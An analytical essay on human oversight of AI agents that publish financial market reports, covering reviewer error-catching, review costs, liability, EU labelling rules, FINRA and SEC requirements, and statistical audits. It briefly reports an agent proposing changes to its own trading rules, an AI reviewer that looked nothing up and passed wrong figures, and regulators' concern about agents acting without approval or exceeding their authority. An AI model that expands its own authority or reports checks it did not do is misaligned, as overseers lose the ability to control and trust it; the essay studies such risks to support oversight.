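A mistake that every model misses will reach readers unless a person catches it. People already do much of the checking of AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. At a market publisher, a person could read every report before publication, read only those that software flags or that could do serious harm, read a sample after publication, or write the agent's rules and read none of the reports.

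### What a reviewer needs

A review is substantive if the reviewer has time to check the report, evidence to check it against, and the power to change or stop it. An editor who can't open the filing can judge only whether the report sounds right. A specialist who has every document but can't change or stop the report can only comment on it. Writing even good rules doesn't count as review, because it doesn't involve checking any report against its sources.

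The best evidence for checking an agent's analysis is its source material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the source document. When they also had an explanation from a language model, they relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting errors. It may also help reviewers to form their own view before reading the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could look at the day's prices and news and note the most likely cause of a fall before reading the agent's explanation.

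### Do serious errors get past software?

The case for having people read every report before publication depends on four premises: software misses some serious errors, people catch them, reviewers can keep pace with the agent, and the delay does less harm than the errors would.

There is good evidence that software misses errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak had made each of the other seven by deleting information from a paper. A market report that leaves out a retailer's sale of 50 shops has the same kind of error. Litvak did not give the papers to human reviewers, who might have missed the seven as well.

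A trading agent provides more direct evidence of what a person adds. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that trades at real market prices with simulated money. Each night it reviews its day and proposes changes to its own trading rules. Software checks, among other things, that a change doesn't give the agent more authority. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator also had to approve each change from these nightly reviews. All six proposals passed the software's checks, but the operator rejected two. Both would have had the agent buy chip makers' shares near the current price after a rise. The operator believed that the industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for lower prices. This was a disagreement about the market, which the software's checks didn't cover.

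Over the next five weeks, 56 such changes took effect without approval, and the software rejected none. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added this way, after a median of eight days.

A person therefore overruled changes that had passed every automated check, but this doesn't prove that the person was right. Zhang, who was both the operator and an author of the study, doesn't report the account's returns and warns that a removed rule wasn't necessarily bad.

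Other faults were real. All four live strategies once stayed in draft status for days, so their stop-losses (instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level) were inactive, while every screen showed the strategies as normal. The system also once recorded trades as submitted although the broker's reply contained no order number. The operator found both faults by hand. A publishing agent could fail similarly, for instance by recording a correction as sent when no subscriber had received it.

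### Do people catch them?

In an experiment that resembles a market editor's work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports, and told them that an AI had supplied the figures. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the task's definitions to find. Review also created mistakes. In one table, only 21% of participants accepted a suggested figure that was correct.

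These results are awkward for market publishers because current agents usually copy digits correctly, and most of their mistakes are about what a number means. Imperfect review still helps. Assuming errors are independent, if 1.2% of claims are wrong and a reviewer catches 77% of them, the chance that a 50-claim memo contains an error falls from 45% to about 13%. If the reviewer catches 31%, it falls only to 34%.

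Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in a real stream of market analysis than in the greenhouse-gas experiment, because people tend to miss things that are rare. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the experiment's results were wrong, whereas software refuted fewer than 2% of claims in the memos that Luo and colleagues tested.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven judgements did slightly worse than a single student, because voting helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. A publisher with several reviewers should therefore let any one of them stop a report,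 though this will also cause more false alarms.

People can miss fewer rare cases when their training includes more of them. In a second experiment, on a crowdsourcing platform, only 20% of the images to be labeled were cancerous. People missed fewer of the cancerous images when half of the images used for feedback were cancerous. A publisher could similarly add drafts with known errors to the review queue, tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and make sure none of these drafts is published.

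*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can cost more than verifying less accurate output, because people miss rare errors more often. If an operator eliminates 90% of an agent's errors, a reviewer who reads everything still reads just as much but finds at most a tenth as many errors.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report also says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more accurate afterwards than those who saw three correct ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth didn't improve accuracy either, although a larger one might have.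 People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, so publishers may do better with reviewers who are sceptical of the agent.

Experts are probably less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no such bias, and all four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced financial editor should therefore catch more errors than the participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment did.

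Professionals can still trust AI too much. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-examines an experiment that gave consultants a problem GPT-4 was known to handle badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, in 38 minutes on average. With GPT-4, 60% to 71% answered correctly, depending on whether they had also received an overview of how to prompt it, and they took 26 to 31 minutes.

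Software may also find errors before a person does. In Gao and Xiao's analysis of ten management studies, agents reviewed code that other agents had written. The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the resulting numbers would have looked plausible. The reviewing agents found the substantive errors before people reviewed the work.

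Since the agents checked first, this doesn't show that people would have missed those errors. It does suggest running machine checks before human review, so that people don't spend time on faults software can find. The people in this study were useful earlier, when they checked that each analysis was set up to test the right published claim.

### Can reviewers keep pace?

The Codex memos in Luo and colleagues' study contain about 63 claims each. Assuming a reviewer needs two minutes per claim, one memo takes 126 minutes to review, and 20 memos a day take 42 hours, more than five people can do in eight-hour shifts. Participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment took about 55 seconds per figure, and at that speed the total would be about 19 hours. But those participants already had the right table in front of them, while a reviewer would often have to find it.

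A Codex memo costs about $1.50 to write. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, reviewing it costs another $84. The operator can reduce this bill by having people check fewer claims:

| Arrangement for 20 Codex memos a day | Claims checked per memo | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim before publication | 63 | 42 |
| Check claims that software has not fully verified | 33 | 22 |
| Check only claims that software refuted or couldn't resolve | 4 | 3 |
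| Check every claim in two of the memos after publication | 63 | 4 |
| Write rules and read nothing | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer would not have seen the worst figures in the Home Depot memo, because the software had labelled them verified or partially verified. Three hours of review a day is therefore less useful than it seems.

Flagged review therefore depends on how good the flags are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's, so a publisher can't work out how many reviewers it needs from accuracy alone.

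People should also read some reports that the software hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review with and without such checks for an American food-aid programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review. Even if the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both.

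Reviewers can settle some flagged claims quickly if they can see the reason for the flag. In Hall and colleagues' tests, the verifier sometimes abstained even though the source contained the figures it needed, because it couldn't connect them to the question. It also wrongly rejected an answer because it mistook the value of a company's property and equipment after depreciation for the value before depreciation.

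A heavy workload can worsen people's judgement. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied sell-side analysts, who write research for brokerages' clients. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform. Reports that cited FactSet after that date drew on 26% more sources and were more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, by an average of 0.157 standard deviations.

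Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for at least two companies on the same day. It fell little or not at all among the others. A statistical model that used the same information did not become less accurate, which suggests that the extra material was no worse but busy analysts lacked the attention to digest it. Xue and colleagues could see only which reports cited FactSet, not who had used the AI tool, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

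These analysts were using AI for their own research, not approving an agent's drafts. But a reviewer with a long queue has the same problem. An operator who doubles an agent's output without adding reviewers will probably get a worse review of each report.

### Does the delay cost less than the errors?

In AllPath, the six approval decisions took a median of 8.8 hours. The slowest took more than three days, over a weekend. Changes that needed no approval took effect within about two minutes. If an agent wrote a report every hour and each one waited 8.8 hours for approval, eight or nine reports would usually be in the queue, and some would be out of date before anyone read them.

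The time a reviewer spends is easier to calculate. Lijo treats checking as worthwhile when it costs less than the errors it is expected to prevent. A Codex memo takes 126 minutes to review and has a 37% chance of containing a refuted claim. If the reviewer catches every error, review is worthwhile when a memo with a refuted claim would cause more than 126 / 0.37 ≈ 340 minutes of work, or nearly six hours. For a post with five claims and a 6% chance of an error, the threshold is nearly three hours. Both thresholds double if the reviewer catches only half of the faulty reports. A slightly wrong growth rate may do less damage than this, while a false report of a bankruptcy would do far more.

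The calculation also requires a realistic error rate. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Asking it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped, but when it knew the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. This reviewer was a model, but a human editor who believes an agent's advertised accuracy could also check too little.

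### Publish first, or wait?

The best argument for publishing before human review is that many of these reports would otherwise not exist. Few publishers would pay an editor to spend two hours on a small company's results, and the Associated Press's automated stories showed that investors use such coverage. Many market reports also lose their value within hours. The money saved on editors could pay for a second data feed, which would prevent errors in every report.

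AllPath shows that people can keep overseeing an agent after they stop approving its work in advance. But its operator could delete a bad rule, whereas a publisher can't cancel the trades that readers made because of a false report.

Editors who refuse to publish unread work can cite the United Airlines case, in which the correction came too late for people who had already sold. They can also cite the *FinReportBench* pilot, in which experts gave every report the lowest score and checked whether it was fit to deliver before looking at its detailed components.

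Human review requires enough editors. If a publisher has one reviewer to approve 20 memos a day, that person will approve memos without reviewing them substantively. The case for human review is also much stronger for some reports than for others.

### Three reports

The table compares the four arrangements for a summary of closing prices, a new statistical finding, and a claim that a named company is close to defaulting.

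| Arrangement | Closing-price summary | New statistical finding | Company near default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every such report first | Rarely worth the cost | Worthwhile if the reviewer can see the tests | Necessary |
| Read only flagged reports first | Enough if software compares two price feeds | Risky, because a false finding may pass every check | Safe only if software flags every such claim |
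| Read a sample afterwards | Useful for finding repeated faults | Useful for judging the agent, but late for readers | Too late |
| Write rules and read nothing | Workable for a simple format | Not enough | Acceptable only if the rules ban such claims |

Software can check a closing price against a second feed more reliably than a person can; participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment missed almost a fifth of the wrong digits. A person needs to see only the disagreements and an occasional sample large enough to estimate the agent's error rate. Reading a sample can also reveal why errors occur. The practitioner who read memos for Luo and colleagues found that models sometimes swapped adjacent rows in a table of company forecasts or treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same. An operator who knows this can change the instructions for every later report.

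A statistical finding is rarely urgent, because a real pattern in Friday prices will probably still be there next week. Miao and colleagues' test with experts showed that the finished text is not enough for a review, so the reviewer also needs the log of every test, the code and the results under other defensible measures. If there is no log, the reviewer should hold the report until the agent has tested the pattern on new data.

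The claim that the company has defaulted needs a reviewer who understands corporate debt. A company that has broken a condition of a loan has not necessarily missed a payment, and people without specialist knowledge are bad at catching errors of definition. The reviewer should read the latest filing and the loan terms, check the date of every source and ask the company for a response. A second reviewer with the power to stop the report would be worth the cost. If nobody qualified is on duty, the report should wait until someone is, because lenders who believe a false claim may withdraw the credit the company needs to survive.

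## Who answers for a report that no person wrote

Suppose an agent reads that a retailer has broken a condition of a loan and publishes a report that the company has defaulted. Lenders cut off the retailer's credit and shareholders sell. The company wants someone to explain and correct the mistake, and the people who lost money want someone to pay. The agent can't be held responsible for the mistake or compensate anyone for it.

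### Causing an error, answering for it and paying for it

An agent causes an error if the error would not have happened without something the agent did. Here the agent confused a broken loan condition with a missed payment. Other causes usually contribute, such as vague instructions or the operator's decision to have nobody on duty at night.

Someone who answers for an error owes people an explanation, has the power to put things right, and has something to lose if it happens again. An agent can produce an apology and, if its operator allows, a correction. But its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what went wrong, and the agent loses nothing if readers leave.

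Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be held legally liable, meaning that a court or regulator can make them pay damages or a fine. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

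Legislators could make agents legal persons, as they did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons". But a company has directors and its owners' capital, while an agent would have only the money its operator gave it. An operator who wanted to avoid paying damages could give it very little.

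A harder objection is that the operator may not deserve the blame either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls or can predict what they do well enough to be responsible for it. This argument is persuasive for a single freak error but much less so for frequent ones. At the contamination rates that Luo and colleagues found, an operator who publishes long memos every day can expect many of them to contain a false claim, even without knowing which. We similarly blame someone who sends out untrained drivers when one of them crashes, even if that person couldn't have predicted which one would.

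### The operator, the model's maker and the site that republishes

The operator chose the subject area, the data feeds and the checks, and can stop the agent, so it makes sense for the operator, whether a person or a company, to answer for its reports. Regulators have held people responsible for AI-written text they posted by hand. Beijing's securities regulator penalised Ban for his article about chip orders even though he said an AI tool had generated it.

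The model's maker influences how often its model confuses a broken loan condition with a default, but doesn't choose the retailer or publish the report. Courts have so far given little help to people who sue model makers over false statements. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's false claim about the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the claim had not believed it. Readers of a published report may see no such warning, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would rule if many of them believed a false claim in the report.

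The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as money lost on a bad trade.

A site that republishes the report should answer for choosing to spread the error, even though it didn't cause it, particularly if the report contained an obvious clue, such as the 97-cent share price in the old story about United Airlines. American law largely shields a website from liability for what other people post there, but not for what it writes itself. A site that introduces a mistake in its own AI summary can't expect the same protection.

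Readers who lose money because of an honest mistake in a report often have no claim against anyone. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an electronic news service said he had lost money because a report gave prices without stating that they were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed the case because a news service doesn't owe its ordinary subscribers the duty of care that an adviser owes a client. AI agents make very similar mistakes about units today.

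Fraud claims are also difficult, because the main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. An operator who never reads the reports can say that he didn't know a claim was false, though this defence weakens if he knew that many of the reports' claims were false. EU law is stricter, because its Market Abuse Regulation treats spreading false or misleading signals about a security as manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false.

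### Europe's label for AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is needed if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

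The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain that a deployer needs the power to decide how and for what purpose to use the system, but not technical control over it. The operator of a market agent has that power. An operator outside the EU also counts as a deployer if it foresees people in the EU using the output.

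A site that only passes on someone else's text is not a deployer. The Commission encourages such sites to keep the label, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to, so a copied report can lose its label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt, until they regularly earn money from the activity.

The guidelines require a review by a person with relevant knowledge, who must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, a quick approval, an editorial policy on its own and a review by another AI system do not count. A site like Redazione Zero, where only software checks stories before publication, would have to use the label.

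Reuters' six-second alerts are a harder case. A journalist who knows the subject checks their substance, but only very briefly, and the guidelines set no minimum time for the check.

The exception also lapses if software makes a substantive change after the review. If an editor approves a market report and the publisher then adds an unreviewed AI summary, the publisher must label the summary. The rule is sensible because Bloomberg had to correct dozens of AI summaries on its articles.

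Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. A person, a company or an editorial board can hold it, and under the guidelines the public should be able to find the holder's identity and contact details easily. The exception applies only if someone has read the report and someone accepts this responsibility.

The guidelines probably cover most market commentary, although they do not mention it by name. Their list of public-interest subjects includes any economic or financial development that may be a relevant subject of public debate, and their examples include a listed company's report containing information for investors. A report on an interest-rate decision clearly qualifies, but a note on whether a small company's shares tend to rise on Fridays might not, because it seems unlikely to be a subject of public debate. The guidelines are not binding, and only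 the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Charging for a report doesn't avoid the rule, since a text available to a large number of paying subscribers is still published. A summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as published. Where a label is required, it has to be clear and visible by the time a reader first sees the text. A notice in the last line, like the one on Sina's article about stock-market rumours, would probably come too late.

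The label does not show whether a report is accurate. All 1,440 memos in Luo and colleagues' study would have needed the same label if someone had published them unreviewed in the EU, whether or not they contained a false claim. An editor who properly reviews a report but misses a wrong figure can lawfully omit the label. The rule also gives busy operators little reason to hire reviewers, because adding a label costs almost nothing.

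### American brokerages

In the United States, the duties depend mainly on who publishes the report. Brokerages face the strictest ones, under rules from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates its member firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator.

FINRA has no separate rulebook for agents. Its 2026 oversight report was the first to make them a focus, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, which contains that guidance, lists three risks: agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or reason in ways that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the process and how to record what an agent does. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes six types of agent that member firms are exploring, from fraud detection to trading.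 None is specifically for publishing research. Ruppert also says that the post creates no new requirements.

The advice has since become more specific. FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms have told the regulator that they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

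The older, binding rules include FINRA's Rule 2210, which treats a written message that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days as a retail communication. A registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, normally has to approve such a message before use. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) confirms that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them.

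Two kinds of communication don't need a principal's advance approval: posts on an interactive online forum, and communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and don't promote the firm. A brokerage's agent could therefore publish a plain summary of closing prices without prior approval. The firm must still supervise these communications, and the ban on false or misleading statements still applies.

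A different rule, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, covers reports that analyse the shares of individual companies or industries and give enough information for an investment decision. It excludes general commentary on market conditions, discussions of broad indices and statistical summaries of several companies' results. A report that a retailer's shares look cheap at nine times earnings probably counts as a research report. A firm that publishes one needs procedures to ensure that its facts come from reliable information and that any recommendation has a reasonable basis. The person who approves the report also needs the right registration under FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*.

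The SEC's analyst certification rule, Regulation AC, is the biggest obstacle for a brokerage that wants to publish research without human involvement. Since 2003 it has required research reports from brokers and dealers to include an analyst's statement that the report accurately reflects his or her personal views, and to disclose any pay linked to those views. The rule defines a research analyst as a natural person, so an AI agent can't certify a report. An employee who certifies one without reading it has no basis for saying it reflects his or her views.

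The rules are less strict for research from outside the firm. A qualified person at the brokerage normally has to approve this research after checking it for false statements that a reader should notice or that the firm already knows about. If the outside producer is independent, the firm doesn't have to check for such statements. A brokerage could therefore distribute an independent operator's unread reports with less checking than its own agent's reports would need. It still can't distribute research that it has reason to know is unreliable, and a published contamination rate of 40% might be such a reason.

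Several of these rules may soon change. In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications a principal must approve in advance. It cited the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one reason. The comment period closed in September, and FINRA's October agenda schedules an SEC filing for the second quarter of 2027, so the current approval rule still applies. The agenda also lists guidance on AI tools and simpler research rules, both at an early stage.

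The SEC has approved a proposal by FINRA (2026) to let firms publish projected performance and targeted returns, subject to conditions, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). In December 2025, the SEC also lifted some restrictions that old settlements had imposed on banks' research analysts, according to *SEC Eases Decades-Old Wall Street Analyst Restrictions* (Corso, 2025). That decision concerned conflicts of interest and did not remove the analyst certification requirement.

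### The publisher's exclusion

These brokerage rules do not apply to ordinary news sites. Federal law requires many paid investment advisers to register with the SEC, but it excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that this exclusion covered Christopher Lowe's investment newsletters. Lowe had kept publishing them after the SEC revoked his firm's registration as an adviser, following his convictions for several offences. He didn't need to register to publish the newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice, offered disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, and were not timed to specific market events.

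An agent's hourly reports fit the first condition well because everyone sees the same text, but replies that discuss a user's own holdings fit it badly. A stream that promotes a token for payment fails the second condition. A separate law requires anyone paid by a company to promote its securities to disclose the payment.

The third condition, regular publication, is harder to apply to agents. A report that appears at ten past every hour is regular in the usual sense, but an agent that publishes only when a share price suddenly moves is timing its reports to market events. Newspapers also report such events as they happen, so this timing alone shouldn't disqualify an agent. An account that stays silent for weeks and then urges readers to buy one company's shares is closer to the occasional tipster that the Court had in mind.

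The exclusion only removes the duty to register as an adviser. It doesn't protect fraud or make the publisher's claims more reliable.

### Recommendations in Europe, India and Hong Kong

EU rules on investment recommendations cover more publishers than FINRA's because they apply to anyone who publishes a recommendation, including on social media. Under the Market Abuse Regulation and its detailed rules of 2016, publishers must present recommendations objectively, separate facts from opinions and disclose conflicts of interest. Extra duties apply to investment firms, professional analysts and people who present themselves as experts and repeatedly recommend trades. Journalists can follow equivalent professional codes instead of the detailed rules.

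A recommendation must also identify its producer, including the names and job titles of the people involved. If an agent did all the work, the operator's name may be the only one to give. Naming the operator is useful because it tells readers who can answer for the recommendation.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, amended its rules in December 2024 to make registered research analysts who use AI tools solely responsible for research based on the tools' output, however small the tools' role. Guidelines from January 2025 also require analysts to tell clients how far they use AI. Neither the rules nor the guidelines require a person to approve each report.

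Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models for investment research, advice or recommendations as high-risk in a November 2024 circular. Licensed firms that use them this way should have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The circular covers licensed firms, so an unlicensed news site doesn't become subject to it simply by using an agent.

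### A brokerage, a news site and an anonymous account

Suppose three operators run the same agent, and it reports that a retailer's sales fell 16% and that investors should sell. Sales actually fell 6%.

An American brokerage would need a principal's approval to publish an agent's recommendation, and an analyst's certification if the item is a research report. Publishing without them would break the rules whether or not the item contained an error. Customers and regulators know whom to contact, and the firm could lose its licence. A brokerage may therefore let its agent publish only price summaries.

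A general news site in the United States could publish the item without anyone's approval if it met the conditions in *Lowe*. For readers in the EU, the item would need either a label or a proper review and a publisher who takes responsibility for it. The European rules on recommendations would also apply to the advice to sell. If the site had only reported the fall in sales, those rules probably wouldn't apply, although the false figure might do just as much harm.

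The anonymous social-media account is the hardest to deal with. In the EU, an owner who runs one as a hobby doesn't have to label its posts, but an owner who regularly earns money from it does. The rules on recommendations would require a name in either case. An account that replies to other users also can't stay anonymous if it follows the Commission's guidelines, under which agents should be designed to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

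These duties have little effect if nobody can find the owner. The platform that carries the posts is not a deployer, and a national regulator may have neither the owner's name nor an address in its jurisdiction. Much of the EU market law on cryptocurrencies, which aixbt posts about, is also in a separate regulation. An account whose owner can't be found is therefore the least likely to face consequences, even though readers have the most reason to distrust it.

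### Should a person have to sign every report?

The main argument for mandatory sign-off is that damages paid later can't undo the harm a false report has done. A required signature also stops the operator, the model's maker and the data supplier from blaming one another, and it limits the number of reports published to what people can read.

FINRA's figures show that communications approved by a principal don't always comply with its standards. A principal has to approve a communication before a firm files it with the regulator. Of the 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff found that 10%, or about 17,000, broke its standards. The rate was 24% for the 4,501 filed before use, about 29% of which came from new firms. A breach isn't necessarily a false statement, and the figures don't show how much worse the communications would have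 been without approval.

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. An employee with too many reports to check will still have their name on the mistakes they miss. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Supporters of sign-off can reply that the law should then penalise the employer who set the workload. They would be right, but they would also be conceding that the operator's responsibility matters more than the signature.

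Opponents of mandatory human sign-off argue that people have a right to express an opinion about a share without a licence, and that the requirement would end much of the coverage of small companies. They also argue that if operators have to pay for the harm they cause, they already have a reason to be careful and can decide for themselves whether people or software should do the checking.

That last step is weak because operators often don't have to pay for readers' losses. If a false report costs each of 500 readers $40, the total loss is $20,000, but no one will hire a lawyer over $40, and a court might dismiss the claim anyway. The free-speech argument is stronger, but it supports a right to publish rather than a right to avoid being identified. Requiring a responsible operator doesn't ban any opinion. The requirement could still deter people who fear retaliation, such as critics of a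 powerful company, so a regulator or platform could keep the operator's name confidential and release it only after a serious complaint.

Every stream of reports should have a responsible operator, but only recommendations and claims that could ruin a company should need a substantive review before publication. That would be a better rule than requiring a signature on every report. FINRA's proposal moves in this direction. It lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the product's complexity and whether the text makes a recommendation. The list is not exhaustive, and the most useful addition for AI-written reports would be the measured error rate of the system that writes them.

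## What audits and track records can show about a stream

An error rate helps a reader only if it was measured for the kind of claim the reader wants to use. How much trust each kind of claim warrants depends on its measured reliability, so a reader might sensibly accept an agent's closing prices, check its growth rates and ignore its forecasts.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that people would trust the system less if it got worse at its job. Someone who believes an agent because it sounds confident would go on believing it if its error rate doubled. That person may still be right to trust the agent for now, since trust can be appropriate without clear evidence behind it, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out.

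### Familiarity, good prose and AI labels

A reader can become familiar with a stream over a long time without checking its accuracy. Khemani read more than 1,000 of aixbt's posts and replies, found every one delightful and noticed no major missteps. He doesn't report comparing a sample of them with their sources, so his essay is better evidence that the posts are enjoyable than that they are accurate.

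Style also affects trust. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults personal finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Style had a broader effect on people's judgments of the advice than the label naming its source did, and people still preferred the planner's style when there was no label. A language model can write in that style as easily as in the others.

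Long explanations can also mislead readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested were old, but there is little reason to think readers would respond differently now. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, which would help readers if an agent used them mainly for claims it gets wrong.

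Unlike good prose, an AI label makes readers trust a text less, but it isn't a guide to accuracy either. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, which for half of them ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, although the text was identical. Listing an article's sources may reduce the distrust that an AI label causes, as it did in a study cited in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026).

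### What a random audit can establish

In a random audit, an auditor checks a random sample of published claims against independent evidence. The auditor should draw the sample after publication, so that the operator can't take special care over the claims in it.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

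A rate just below 1% could still leave about 40% of 50-claim memos with an error, so a clean audit of 300 claims says little about whole memos. Measuring a rate also takes more claims than putting a ceiling on it. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number needed for 95% confidence is:

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* at 1.2% and *m* at half a percentage point, this comes to about 1,800 claims. At two minutes per claim, the work adds up as follows:

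| What the auditor wants to show | Sample needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of claims are wrong | 300 claims, no errors | 10 |
| Fewer than 0.1% of claims are wrong | 3,000 claims, no errors | 100 |
| Fewer than 5% of 50-claim memos contain an error | 59 whole memos, no errors | 98 |
| The error rate is 1.2%, give or take half a point | 1,800 claims | 60 |

Sixty hours is a lot for a hobbyist, but far less than a publisher would need to have someone review every memo. For the claim-based samples, the auditor should draw claims from many memos. Reading 36 memos in full would also give 1,800 claims, but they would provide less information because errors cluster within memos.

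These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. The people who checked greenhouse-gas figures caught only 31% of the errors that depended on a definition. If an auditor did no better, finding no errors in 300 claims would show only that the rate of such errors was below about 3.2%.

Readers may not use a published result well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. The AI's explanations made them more confident but not more accurate.

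### When an old audit stops applying

An audit describes the system that produced the sample. If the operator changes the model, the new one may make different mistakes and analytical choices. For example, Opus agents mostly measured trading volume in dollars, while Codex agents nearly always measured it in shares. A new price feed may treat share splits differently. Market conditions matter even if the operator changes nothing, because an agent audited in a quiet period has had few chances to misread a trading halt or a default.

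An agent that publishes five claims an hour takes two and a half days to produce 300 claims and 15 days to produce 1,800. An operator who changes something every week will never have a precise error rate for the current system, but can still check the first 300 claims after each change. Even 30 claims would probably reveal a serious fault. If a change raised the error rate to 10%, 30 claims would have a 96% chance of including at least one error.

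### How bad are the errors?

Two streams can each have 12 errors per 1,000 claims yet deserve very different levels of trust. In one, all 12 might be slips in the last decimal place. In the other, one of the 12 might be a false report that a company has defaulted. An auditor should grade each error by the harm it could do and publish the grades beside the error count.

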